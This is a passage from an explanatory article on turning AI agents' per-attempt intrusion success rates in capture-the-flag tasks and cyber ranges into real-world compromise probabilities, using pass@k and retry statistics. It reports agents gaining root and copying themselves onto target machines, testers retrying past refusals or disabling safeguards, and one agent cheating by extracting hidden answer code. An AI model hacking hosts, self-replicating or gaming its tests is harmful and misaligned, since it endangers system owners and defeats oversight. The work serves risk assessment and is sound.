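# Converting AI agents' per-attempt intrusion success rates into real-world per-target compromise probabilities

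## Attempts, targets and the probabilities that get confused

AI developers, government institutes and university groups test how well AI systems can break into computers. They usually publish the results as percentages, such as the share of attempts in which a system got into a machine set up for the test. Assessing the risk of real attacks requires the probability that an attacker gains control of a particular computer in real use, which has its own software and owner and may have someone monitoring it. A test percentage is evidence about that probability, but it can be far too high or far too low, depending largely on factors the test did not measure.

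### What the tests consist of

The systems under test are agents. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, passes its output to tools such as a command line, feeds back the results and lets it continue. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its Codex harness, and the same model may well score differently in another harness.

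The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task, a prepared puzzle that an agent should have to solve to obtain a secret string, the flag. *Capture the Flags* (2026) gives an example from Cybench, a widely used collection of such tasks. The participant receives an encrypted message containing the flag, along with the code that encrypted it, and has to work out how to reverse the encryption. Grading is easy because the agent either produces the right string or doesn't. But the string is imperfect proof of skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges, distinguishes genuine exploits from flags that agents recovered by a shortcut. The Cybench example involves no computer to break into, so a success rate on puzzles like it measures a relevant skill, not the rate at which machines are compromised.

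A cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines with running services and some weaknesses, comes closer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges for testing frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *AgentCyberRange*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), describes eight ranges with 156 machines in total, of which 43 (28%) lie on an intended attack path and 113 are decoys. That proportion is a design decision. It makes the exercise more realistic than a range in which every machine can be compromised, but it does not estimate how many machines in a real company could be compromised.

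### Attempts, hosts and campaigns

A host is one computer reachable over a network, and a network can contain many hosts. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, which requires getting through a whole network, in 6 of 10 attempts. The chance of compromising any single host in that network could be much higher than 60%.

An attempt, or run, is one start-to-finish try by an agent at one target, within a fixed budget of steps, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time or money. The per-attempt success rate is the share of attempts that reach the test's stated goal. Budgets vary widely. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its narrow tasks and 100 million for each attempt on a range. Liu and colleagues limited steps instead of tokens, allowing 150 for attacks on web applications and 500 for attacks inside a network,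 with a two-hour limit on both.

Real attackers have no such fixed stopping point. A campaign is all the attempts one attacker makes on one host before succeeding, giving up or losing access for good. The owner of a host faces a whole campaign, not just the individual attempts that testers observe. The per-target compromise probability is the probability that a given real host is compromised at some point in the campaign against it.

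A measure called pass@k sits between the two. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted it from earlier work on programs that write code and supplied the now-standard estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose a test has two machines, and each attempt has a 40% chance of success on machine A and no chance on machine B. If the agent makes equal numbers of attempts on both, its per-attempt success rate is about 20%. With three attempts at each machine, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, on A and still zero on B, so pass@3 is 39%. Both 20% and 39% correctly summarize the agent's performance across the test, but neither is its probability of success on either machine.

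Published results mix these figures. On the Fudan group's web tasks, GPT-5.5 with Codex solved 19% of tasks in a single attempt, averaged 16% over three attempts, and solved 28% at least once in three attempts. Liu and colleagues label the 16% "Pass@3 (Avg.)", although an average over single attempts estimates pass@1. Most people use pass@3 to mean the 28%, but the abstract gives only the 16%. Similarly, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks, but for another set it gives the share of challenges that the model solved at least once, 20 of 22 (91%). The difference between 59% and 91% doesn't show that the second set was easier.

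### Four questions behind one percentage

Suppose a headline announces that an AI agent hacks computers with "20% success". Readers are liable to take this as the answer to any of the following:

1. Will one more attempt on this test machine succeed?
2. Will this named real host fall?
3. What share of the hosts that an attacker meets will fall?
4. Will at least one of many hosts fall?

The headline figure is close only to the probability that one more attempt succeeds, and even there the reader needs to know what the testers averaged. As Anthropic notes, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, so an average over many machines may be a poor forecast for the next attempt on any of them. The estimate's precision also depends on the number of attempts. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 31% and 83% (95% interval). Even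 a perfect score leaves uncertainty. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardest range in every completed run, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the newer model's score as 12 out of 12. An agent with a true rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

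An agent's per-attempt success rate in a test may be nearly irrelevant to a particular real host. If the host has no weakness that the agent can find and use, the probability of compromise is zero, whatever the agent scored. If it does have one, and the attacker can make five independent attempts with a 20% chance each, the probability is 67%. The owner cannot learn which case applies by measuring the 20% more carefully. AISI gave the Zero Energy network stronger security controls than The Last Ones and did not deliberately plant a way in, so the result is better evidence about real networks than most range results are. However, it covers only one network, which the models attacked with their safeguards switched off.

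The choice of what to count can also raise the figure for a single host. The Fudan group's web tasks are 110 individual vulnerabilities spread over 15 applications. GPT-5.5 found 31 of them in three attempts, which gives the 28%. Liu and colleagues also mention that those 31 were spread over 12 applications, so the agent found at least one flaw in 80% of the applications. That isn't a compromise rate, because not every flaw gives control of the underlying machine, but it is probably the more relevant number for somebody running one of those applications.

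The share of hosts compromised, among all the hosts an attacker meets, is a population average that depends on the exploitable share $v$, the fraction of hosts with a weakness that the agent could find and use. If $v$ is 5% and one attempt succeeds 20% of the time on exploitable hosts, a single attempt on each host will compromise 5% × 20% = 1% of the hosts met. That is one-twentieth of the 20% success rate, though the agent's skill is the same. The test can't be used to estimate $v$, because its designers choose how many of its machines are exploitable.

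The chance that at least one of many hosts falls moves in the other direction. Write $p_i$ for the chance that one attempt succeeds on host $i$, and let an attacker make one attempt on each of $N$ hosts. If the outcomes are independent,

$$P(\text{at least one falls}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

With $N = 100$ and every $p_i$ equal to 1%, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, so the attacker will probably get into at least one host. The probability for any particular host is still 1%. If an owner learns that at least one of the hundred was compromised, but not which, the probability that it was theirs rises to only 1.6%. People confuse these probabilities in both directions: the owner of one server reads the 63% and thinks that the server is probably compromised, or a commentator reads the 1% and thinks that the attacker will probably fail.

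That calculation assumes that the hosts are compromised independently. Suppose instead that all hundred run the same software, and that the agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into it, which would compromise every host. Each host still has a 1% chance of being compromised, and the average number lost is still one. But the chance of losing at least one is now 1%, and when that happens the attacker gets all hundred. The exponent in the formula counts hosts. Using it to count a hundred attempts at one host would also give 63%, but that would be correct only if each attempt had a 1% chance of success regardless of earlier failures, which is not true of a host with no usable weakness.

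### Why the conversion matters

The relevant probability depends on the threat. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, which is about misuse by people, contrasts attackers who try many targets and will take any victim with attackers who want one specific system. The first kind can accept a 1% success rate if attempts are cheap. A state-backed group going after one sensitive target may lose its way in if a single failure alerts the defenders, so a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more to it than cost. The same test result could therefore be alarming for small businesses in general but weak evidence of the risk to a well-guarded ministry.

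Developers' own safety rules also depend on this conversion. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company will do as its models gain dangerous abilities, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Because that condition concerns real systems, anyone who uses results from prepared machines to judge whether a model meets it is relying on a conversion, even if it is never written down.

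The other worry is an agent that spreads by taking over machines and installing copies of itself, either because people released it to do so or on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this from start to finish. One freely downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, left a working copy of itself on the target in 16 of 48 attempts (33%), excluding runs in which it refused the task. The researchers named the target in the agent's instructions, gave the target a single easy weakness and put no defences around it.

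Spread depends on whether each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, the population dies out. The chance of at least one success somewhere does not measure this. If a copy succeeded on 1% of the hosts it tried, it would have to try more than a hundred in its lifetime. The relevant share may be far smaller, because a host must have a usable weakness and also the graphics processors and disk space to run the model. If, purely for illustration, one host in a thousand qualified, a 33% success rate on those hosts would mean trying about 3,000 hosts for each new copy. Air and colleagues did not test the search for targets, and they think finding suitable hosts is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

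A conversion must start by establishing what the reported rate counted as success, which runs the testers left out and how large a budget each attempt had. It then has to account for the number of attempts $k$ on the same host and for between-target variation, meaning differences among hosts in $p_i$, which limits how much repetition can achieve. Failed attempts cost money, and each carries a closing probability $d$, the chance that it leads to detection, blocking or repair that ends further attempts on that host. Real machines differ from test machines, both in $p_i$ and in the share $v$ that have a usable weakness. How an attacker arrives at a host also matters, because hosts fixed in advance, hosts picked because they look vulnerable and hosts met at random will differ in $v$. Records of actual intrusions provide an outside check on the result.

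## What a reported success rate counts

A reported success rate depends on what testers count as success, which runs they leave out, what the agent knows at the start and how long it may run. Changing one of these choices can move the rate more than switching to a better model would. The self-replication study by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research is a good example because it includes counts for every stage of the experiments, so anyone can recompute the rates.

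### Which event counts as success

Air and colleagues tracked each run through eight milestones. In the first four, the agent finds the target's web application, obtains login credentials, logs in to the machine and gains root (full administrative control). In the last four, it finds a language model's files, copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the target, starts a server there to run the model, and gets the new copy to answer requests. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered.

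Qwen3.5-122B, the largest freely downloadable model in the study, did not refuse in 47 runs against the first target. It found the application in 45 of them, obtained credentials in 34, logged in in 31 and got root in 30 (64%). Only 9 runs (19%) produced a working copy. In 15 of the 30 runs with root, the agent failed at the next step, which was to launch a second agent to do the copying.

The 64% figure is the relevant one for the per-target compromise probability, because the server's owner has lost control of it whether or not a language model ends up running there. For the risk of an agent spreading from machine to machine, the relevant figure is 19%, since a compromised host without a working copy doesn't attack other machines.

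Confusing the two events also leads to wrong conclusions about progress. In the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. Opus 4 got root in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, so the improvement was in moving and starting a large model on an unfamiliar machine. The target was too easy to show whether hacking ability had improved. OpenAI's GPT-5 got root in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

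The milestone tables also contain step rates, which are easy to misuse. A step rate is the share of runs reaching a milestone among those that reached the one before. In all nine runs in which Qwen3.5-122B got the weights across, the copy went on to answer requests, but that 100% rate excludes the runs that failed earlier. Multiplying the step rates gives the overall rate (30/47 × 9/30 = 9/47), so if a real host differs from the test machine at only one step, an analyst can replace that step's rate and keep the others.

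Root was also unusually easy to get in these tests. Each application held login credentials for the underlying server, which real web applications rarely expose, and 30 of the 31 runs that logged in to the first target went on to get root. On a real machine, an attacker who had broken into the application would typically need further steps to control the operating system. Counting entry into the application and counting root could therefore give nearly the same success rate in these tests but very different rates elsewhere.

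### Refusals and other runs left out

Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, and Air and colleagues left those runs out of their headline rates. Counting them lowers the share of runs that produced a working copy from 9 of 47 (19%) to 9 of 124 (7%). For GPT-5.4, counting refusals lowers the share from 12 of 36 (33%) to 12 of 82 (15%). Agents refused in 517 of the 1,153 runs across the twelve experiments in the study's refusal counts, so the headline rates cover just over half of the runs.

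| Model, first target | Runs (refused) | Root, refusals excluded | Root, all runs | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 (77) | 64% | 24% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 (11) | 58% | 47% | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 (46) | 94% | 41% | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 (0) | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie at 33% in the study's own comparison. GPT-5.4 is far ahead if success means gaining root and refusals are excluded. If refusals are included, Qwen3.6-27B is ahead under both definitions of success.

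Which denominator to use depends on who is running the agent. Anyone can download the Qwen models, and AISI points out that people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by retrying a few times. For an operator who has the weights, the rate without refusals is the better starting point. Someone using GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's service can't retrain it, so 15% is closer to what they would get if they have no other way around the refusals.

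An agent that refuses at the outset never touches the target, so the operator loses a little time and money but the defender has nothing to detect. If detection is what limits a campaign, such refusals shouldn't count as attempts on the host, even if the operator can't prevent them. They belong in the denominator if the operator has a limited number of runs, or if each refusal might get the operator's account closed.

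Using 19% for an operator who has removed the refusals also assumes that the 77 refused runs would have succeeded as often as the other 47. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 7% (9 of 124), if all the refused runs would have failed, to 69% (86 of 124), if all would have succeeded. The assumption seems reasonable because every run faced the same target, but refusals varied with how the prompt described the task, and Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the prompt across the study. Both 7% and 19% are averages over prompts that the researchers picked, whereas a real operator would presumably settle on whichever worked best.

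Neither denominator fits an agent that tries to spread on its own initiative. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it would try), and they measured only capability. Estimating this threat requires multiplying the 19% by the probability that the agent tries to replicate, and how often a model refuses a person's instruction is poor evidence of that probability.

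Testers also have to decide what to do with runs in which the agent cheats. METR (2026), a research non-profit, faced this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR reports a time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. For a conversion to real hosts, a run that exploits the test's own machinery should count as a failure, because a real host has no answer file. A run that gets in through a weakness in the target that the designers overlooked should count as a success, because real attackers do the same.

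Evaluators must also decide how to count technical breakdowns. When a Palisade run failed after the second agent had started, it was usually because the agent had run out of room for text in its working memory or a file transfer had timed out. Air and colleagues sensibly counted these runs as failures, because an attacker with the same equipment would have the same trouble. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI-led study of how scores depend on budget, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) instead repeated any run in which a single call to the model had exceeded a 90-minute limit. Repeating runs suits a study of what models can do, but it would be a mistake in an estimate of how often an unreliable setup succeeds. AISI's perfect scores on Zero Energy cover only completed runs, so a careful user of the result will want to know how many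 runs did not complete, and why.

### What the agent was told, and what it was up against

The Palisade prompts named the target, gave its address, and told the agent to gain root and not to stop until the copying was under way. They did not name the kind of weakness, but three of the seven framings that the researchers put at the top of the prompt disclosed that the targets were deliberately vulnerable. An agent with that information has good reason to keep looking. An attacker facing an unfamiliar server doesn't know whether there is a way in, and may give up on a vulnerable host or waste the whole budget on a secure one.

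Feedback during the run also gives the agent information. McFadyen and colleagues compared agents that were told whether each answer was correct with agents that were told only that their answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the chance to resubmit raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. The agents in AISI's hacking tests were also told whether they had completed the task. Such feedback probably distorts hacking results less than exam results, because an intruder can usually tell whether an intrusion has worked.

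Because every target had one easy weakness and no defences, the rates measure $p_i$ only for a few easy hosts. Even among these, $p_i$ varied widely. Qwen3.5-122B got root in 64% of runs against the first target and 94% (107 of 114) against the second, which had a different weakness. Air and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the second weakness giving the agent direct control, which let it skip the login step. The share of runs that produced a working copy fell from 19% to 9% (10 of 114), though with counts this small the fall could be chance. The attacker in the second experiment was the same model, but its setup differed slightly because it was a copy that an earlier run had installed.

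Refusal rates varied even more. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% in the third stage, where the researchers suspect that the name of one target, which appeared in the prompt, triggered the refusals. With refusals included, the share of runs that got root was 24%, 94% and 21%. Each rate applies to one combination of agent, prompt and target, and an average over the three would mostly reflect how many runs the researchers devoted to each.

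### How large one attempt is

A per-attempt success rate is incomplete without the attempt's budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a clear example. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on narrow hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

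That task is part of a broader pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint investigation with Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If $B$ is the token budget of one attempt and $p(B)$ the average success rate across a set of tasks, then over the range that AISI tested

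$$p(B) \approx a + b \log_2 B$$

where $b$ is the gain from one doubling and $a$ is a constant. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the model's ability.

Ten attempts with a small budget $B$ and one attempt with budget $10B$ use the same number of tokens, but they can have different chances of success. For a single host $i$, the chance is $1 - (1 - p_i(B))^{10}$ for the ten attempts, if they are independent, and $p_i(10B)$ for the single attempt, and neither can be calculated from the other.

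AISI illustrates the danger of small budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is an average gain of about 5.4 points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings, and at that rate one attempt with 20 million tokens would succeed about 23% of the time. Splitting those tokens into ten attempts of 2 million each would succeed 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) if every task has the same 5% chance per attempt, but only 5% of the time if the model always solves one task in twenty at that budget and never solves the rest. The single long attempt falls between these extremes, so the 5% rate alone isn't enough to determine which approach is better.

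The difference arises because a long attempt keeps what the agent has learned so far, while a new attempt starts over. If breaking into a host takes 5 million tokens of work, no number of fresh attempts limited to 2 million tokens each will do it. But starting over gives another chance to an agent that has made a fatal mistake early on, which could otherwise use the rest of a large token budget without achieving anything.

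McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on five benchmarks, none of them about hacking. They compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if at least one succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on a set of medical conversations, both of which models answer without tools. On the other three benchmarks, where the model uses tools in a persistent environment, the gains were only 3 to 6 points. Ten short runs overtook the long one on those three only near the largest budget tested, which was between 23 and 30 million tokens for one set of programming tasks. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with a split budget on a set of research-level mathematics problems.

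Hacking also involves using tools in a persistent environment, so it probably resembles these three benchmarks more than the question sets. If so, an estimate built from many short attempts will tend to understate what a patient attacker could do with a strong recent model. This is an extrapolation, since the comparison did not include hacking tasks.

### Results on The Last Ones

AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, illustrates all of these choices. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first results in which a model completed all 32 steps. AISI later added results for a newer version of the same model and for GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) published the comparison. All figures below come from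 attempts limited to 100 million tokens.

| Agent | Attempts that completed the range | Average steps reached, of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | not stated | 11 | CAISI |
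| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | CAISI |

One numerical column gives the average share of steps completed, and the other gives the share of attempts that completed the whole range. Kimi K3 averaged 53% of the steps and completed the range in 10% of attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 69% of the steps and completed the range in 30% of attempts. The average share of steps measures progress, so it would be wrong to use it in any formula that calls for a probability. Each model had only ten attempts, so the 95% intervals for the completion rates are wide (about 11% to 60% for three successes), and the table alone can't show that the newer Mythos Preview is more reliable than the older one.

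Every attempt began after the attacker had gained access to the network, so the completion rates are conditional on an earlier success that AISI did not measure in this test. The American models in the July comparison ran with their safeguards disabled to reduce refusals, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The 7 in 10 rate therefore comes from a model that ordinary customers can't use in that form, but the 1 in 10 rate comes from Kimi K3 much as the public can get it.

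The limit of 100 million tokens matters for most of these agents. McFadyen and colleagues examined AISI's curves of average steps against tokens used and found that three of five models were still making progress at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flattened out at a low level, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and the newer Mythos Preview had flattened out at a high one. For a model still improving at the limit, such as the first version of Mythos Preview, a result of 3 of 10 is better treated as a lower estimate for an attacker who can use more tokens. AISI also had less data at high token counts for three of the older models, with 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million.

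Unlike many testers, AISI publishes its limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published accounts of results on their seven benchmarks, two of which are AISI's hacking tests. They found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47, and no number of attempts per task in 34.

### A checklist for a published rate

A rate that leaves some of these questions open may still serve as a rough bound, but it isn't ready for use as $p_i$:

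1. Which event counted as success: entry to an application, root on one host, completion of a whole network, or a working copy?
2. What access did the agent have when the attempt began?
3. How many runs did the testers start, and what did they do with refusals, cheating and technical failures?
4. Would the operator in question face the same refusals and safeguards?
5. Did the agent know the target's address, that a weakness existed, or whether it had succeeded?
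6. Which targets did it attack, how many times each, and did the designers plant the weakness?
7. Which model and harness did the testers use, what was the budget of one attempt, and was success still rising when it ran out?

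## Repeated attempts on the same host

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the per-target compromise probability depends on a series of attempts. The usual one-line formula for getting from one attempt to many is correct for a single host under fairly strict conditions, but it gives badly wrong results when applied to a success rate averaged over hosts that differ.

### The retry formula and its assumptions

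If one attempt succeeds on host $i$ with probability $p_i$, it fails with probability $1 - p_i$. When attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $1 - p_i$ multiplied by itself $k$ times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$P_i(k) = 1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

For a host with $p_i = 20\%$, the probability of compromise is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. For a host with $p_i = 1\%$, it takes 69 attempts to reach 50% and 299 to reach 95%.

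The formula holds only if $p_i$ stays constant, but $p_i$ changes if the owner repairs a weakness during the campaign or the attacker switches to a better model.

The formula also assumes that, for a given $p_i$, the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. An agent that reads notes from its earlier failures violates this assumption. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones. In *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labour-market tasks, later attempts use feedback on earlier submissions, so the standard pass@k calculation doesn't apply. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends scoring penetration-testing agents, which attack systems with the owner's permission, on everything they find over $k$ runs against the same target. Runs without memory measure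 the benefit of starting afresh, and comparing them with runs that keep notes shows whether the notes add anything. A real attacker has little reason to discard the notes, so the formula probably understates the risk when attempts can build on each other. Shared causes of failure, such as an outage at the company that serves the model, make it overstate the risk.

Finally, the host has to return to its starting state after each attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents doing office work, warns that pass@k becomes unreliable if two attempts share database records, saved tool results or side effects. Testers can reset the host between attempts, but a real host stays as the last attempt left it. A crashed service or an alerted owner may prevent further attempts, while a partial success may leave the next attempt with less to do.

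### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

Testers don't know $p_i$. They have $n$ recorded attempts at a task, of which $c$ succeeded. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues supplied, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ recorded runs, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the estimator therefore averages over every group of $k$ recorded runs, giving the share with at least one success.

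The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those ten runs, 35 include no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 85/120, or 71%. Putting the observed 30% straight into the retry formula gives 66%. This shortcut tends to give slightly low estimates when there are few runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes in its ten attempts, so the estimator returns zero for every $k$ up to ten. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't establish a true probability of zero. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

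For a test with many tasks, the estimate should be computed for each task and then averaged, because averaging the success rates before applying the formula gives a different quantity whenever $k$ is greater than one.

### Why an average rate overstates success

The earlier example of machines A and B extends to a whole population in which one attempt has a 40% chance of success on half of the hosts and no chance on the other half. The retry formula, applied to the average rate of 20%, gives an 89% chance of compromise after ten attempts. But ten attempts will compromise nearly all of the vulnerable hosts ($1 - 0.6^{10}$ is 99.4%) and none of the others, so the true figure is about 50%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

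The formula's mistake is to spread the successes evenly. Real successes come mostly from the easy hosts, and once those have fallen, further attempts go to hosts that are harder than average or can't be compromised at all. In mathematical terms, $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over different hosts is at least as large as its value at the average host:

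$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1 - \left(1 - \mathbb{E}[p_i]\right)^k$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. For two attempts, the shortfall is exactly the variance of $p_i$ across hosts. In the example the variance is 0.04, so pass@2 is 32% instead of the 36% the formula predicts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of language models reasoning within token budgets, also warns about predicting pass@k from a mean success probability.

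The exploitable share $v$ sets the ceiling: pass@k can approach it but never pass it.

### What failures reveal about a host

Real populations rarely consist of just two kinds of host. A common choice for a smoother spread is the beta distribution, which describes how $p_i$ varies between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$ (unrelated to the constants in the earlier formula for token budgets). Its average is $a/(a+b)$. When both parameters are large, the hosts are nearly alike. When both are below 1, most hosts sit near 0 or near 1. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the formula that replaces the simple one:

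$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that $j$ attempts on the same host have already failed. The chance that the next attempt succeeds after $m$ failures is therefore

$$\frac{a}{a+b+m}$$

Each failure is evidence that the host's $p_i$ is low, though $p_i$ itself doesn't change. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the average is again 20%, but the next attempt has a 9% chance of succeeding after three failures and a 4% chance after ten. In the two-type population from the previous example, the chances are 7% and 0.2%. Ten failures are so unlikely on a host with $p_i = 40\%$ that the host is almost certainly in the invulnerable half.

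The more hosts differ in how easy they are to compromise, the more a failed attempt lowers the chance that the next attempt on the same host succeeds. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fitted beta distributions to the results of 16 models on 99 programming problems. Both parameters were well below 1, meaning that success rates clustered near 0 and 1. Under the more detailed of two prompts, differences between problems accounted for a median of 74% of the variance in outcomes. If hosts varied this much and the average success rate were 20%, a single failure would lower the next attempt's chance of success to about 5%. This only illustrates how strong the effect can be, because the data come from programming problems rather than hosts.

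The table compares three populations with the same average.

| Attempts on each host | Every host at 20% | Half at 40%, half at zero | Beta, $a=0.5$, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 87% |

After three attempts the last two columns are practically identical. The two populations also have similar numbers of successes per host. Out of 100 hosts with three attempts each, the two-type population would on average have 61 hosts with no success, 22 with one, 14 with two and 3 with three. The beta population would have 61, 23, 11 and 5. A tester who stopped at three attempts would struggle to tell the populations apart, even though their columns differ by 37 percentage points after a hundred attempts.

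### Hosts with very small chances

If a host has a usable weakness, the chance that every attempt on it has failed shrinks exponentially, but the share of hosts in a population not yet compromised can shrink far more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using records of models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and of people's repeated attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the retry formula predicts. The average over all of them mostly followed a power law, meaning that it fell in proportion to the number of attempts, $k$, raised to a fixed negative power.

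The slow decline comes from targets with tiny success probabilities. If the density of $p_i$ near zero is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, then for large $k$

$$\text{share still standing} \;\propto\; k^{-a}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero. For a beta distribution, the exponent is its parameter $a$. In the population with $a = 0.5$, 39% of hosts survive ten attempts, 21% survive forty and 10% survive 160, so the share roughly halves each time the number of attempts quadruples. After many attempts, most of the surviving hosts would eventually be compromised but have a very low chance of being compromised on each attempt.

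One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, showed no power law. The attackers succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate.

Some hosts may have $p_i$ exactly zero, but the method of Kazdan and colleagues assumes that every success probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. That's reasonable for a model attempting mathematics problems, which always has some chance of guessing the answer, but much less so for an attack on a fully patched server. If a share $1 - v$ of hosts has no usable weakness, the power law describes only how the compromised share approaches its ceiling of $v$.

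Short tests can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one. An agent with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will fail all of three attempts 98.5% of the time, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that if a test makes $n$ attempts at each task and records only how many succeed, the results generally can't determine pass@k for any $k$ greater than $n$, however many tasks the test includes. Adding tasks makes the existing counts more precise, but only more attempts per task can reveal the rare successes.

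A forecast beyond $n$ therefore depends on the choice of model, such as the beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues make a good case for the beta distribution. When checked against 10,000 actual attempts per problem, their beta-based method predicted success after many attempts better than straight-line fits on a logarithmic scale did. But Singh and Singh found a set of school-level mathematics problems on which the beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Most of those remaining failures came from one problem, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts.

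### Testing the formula on AgentCyberRange

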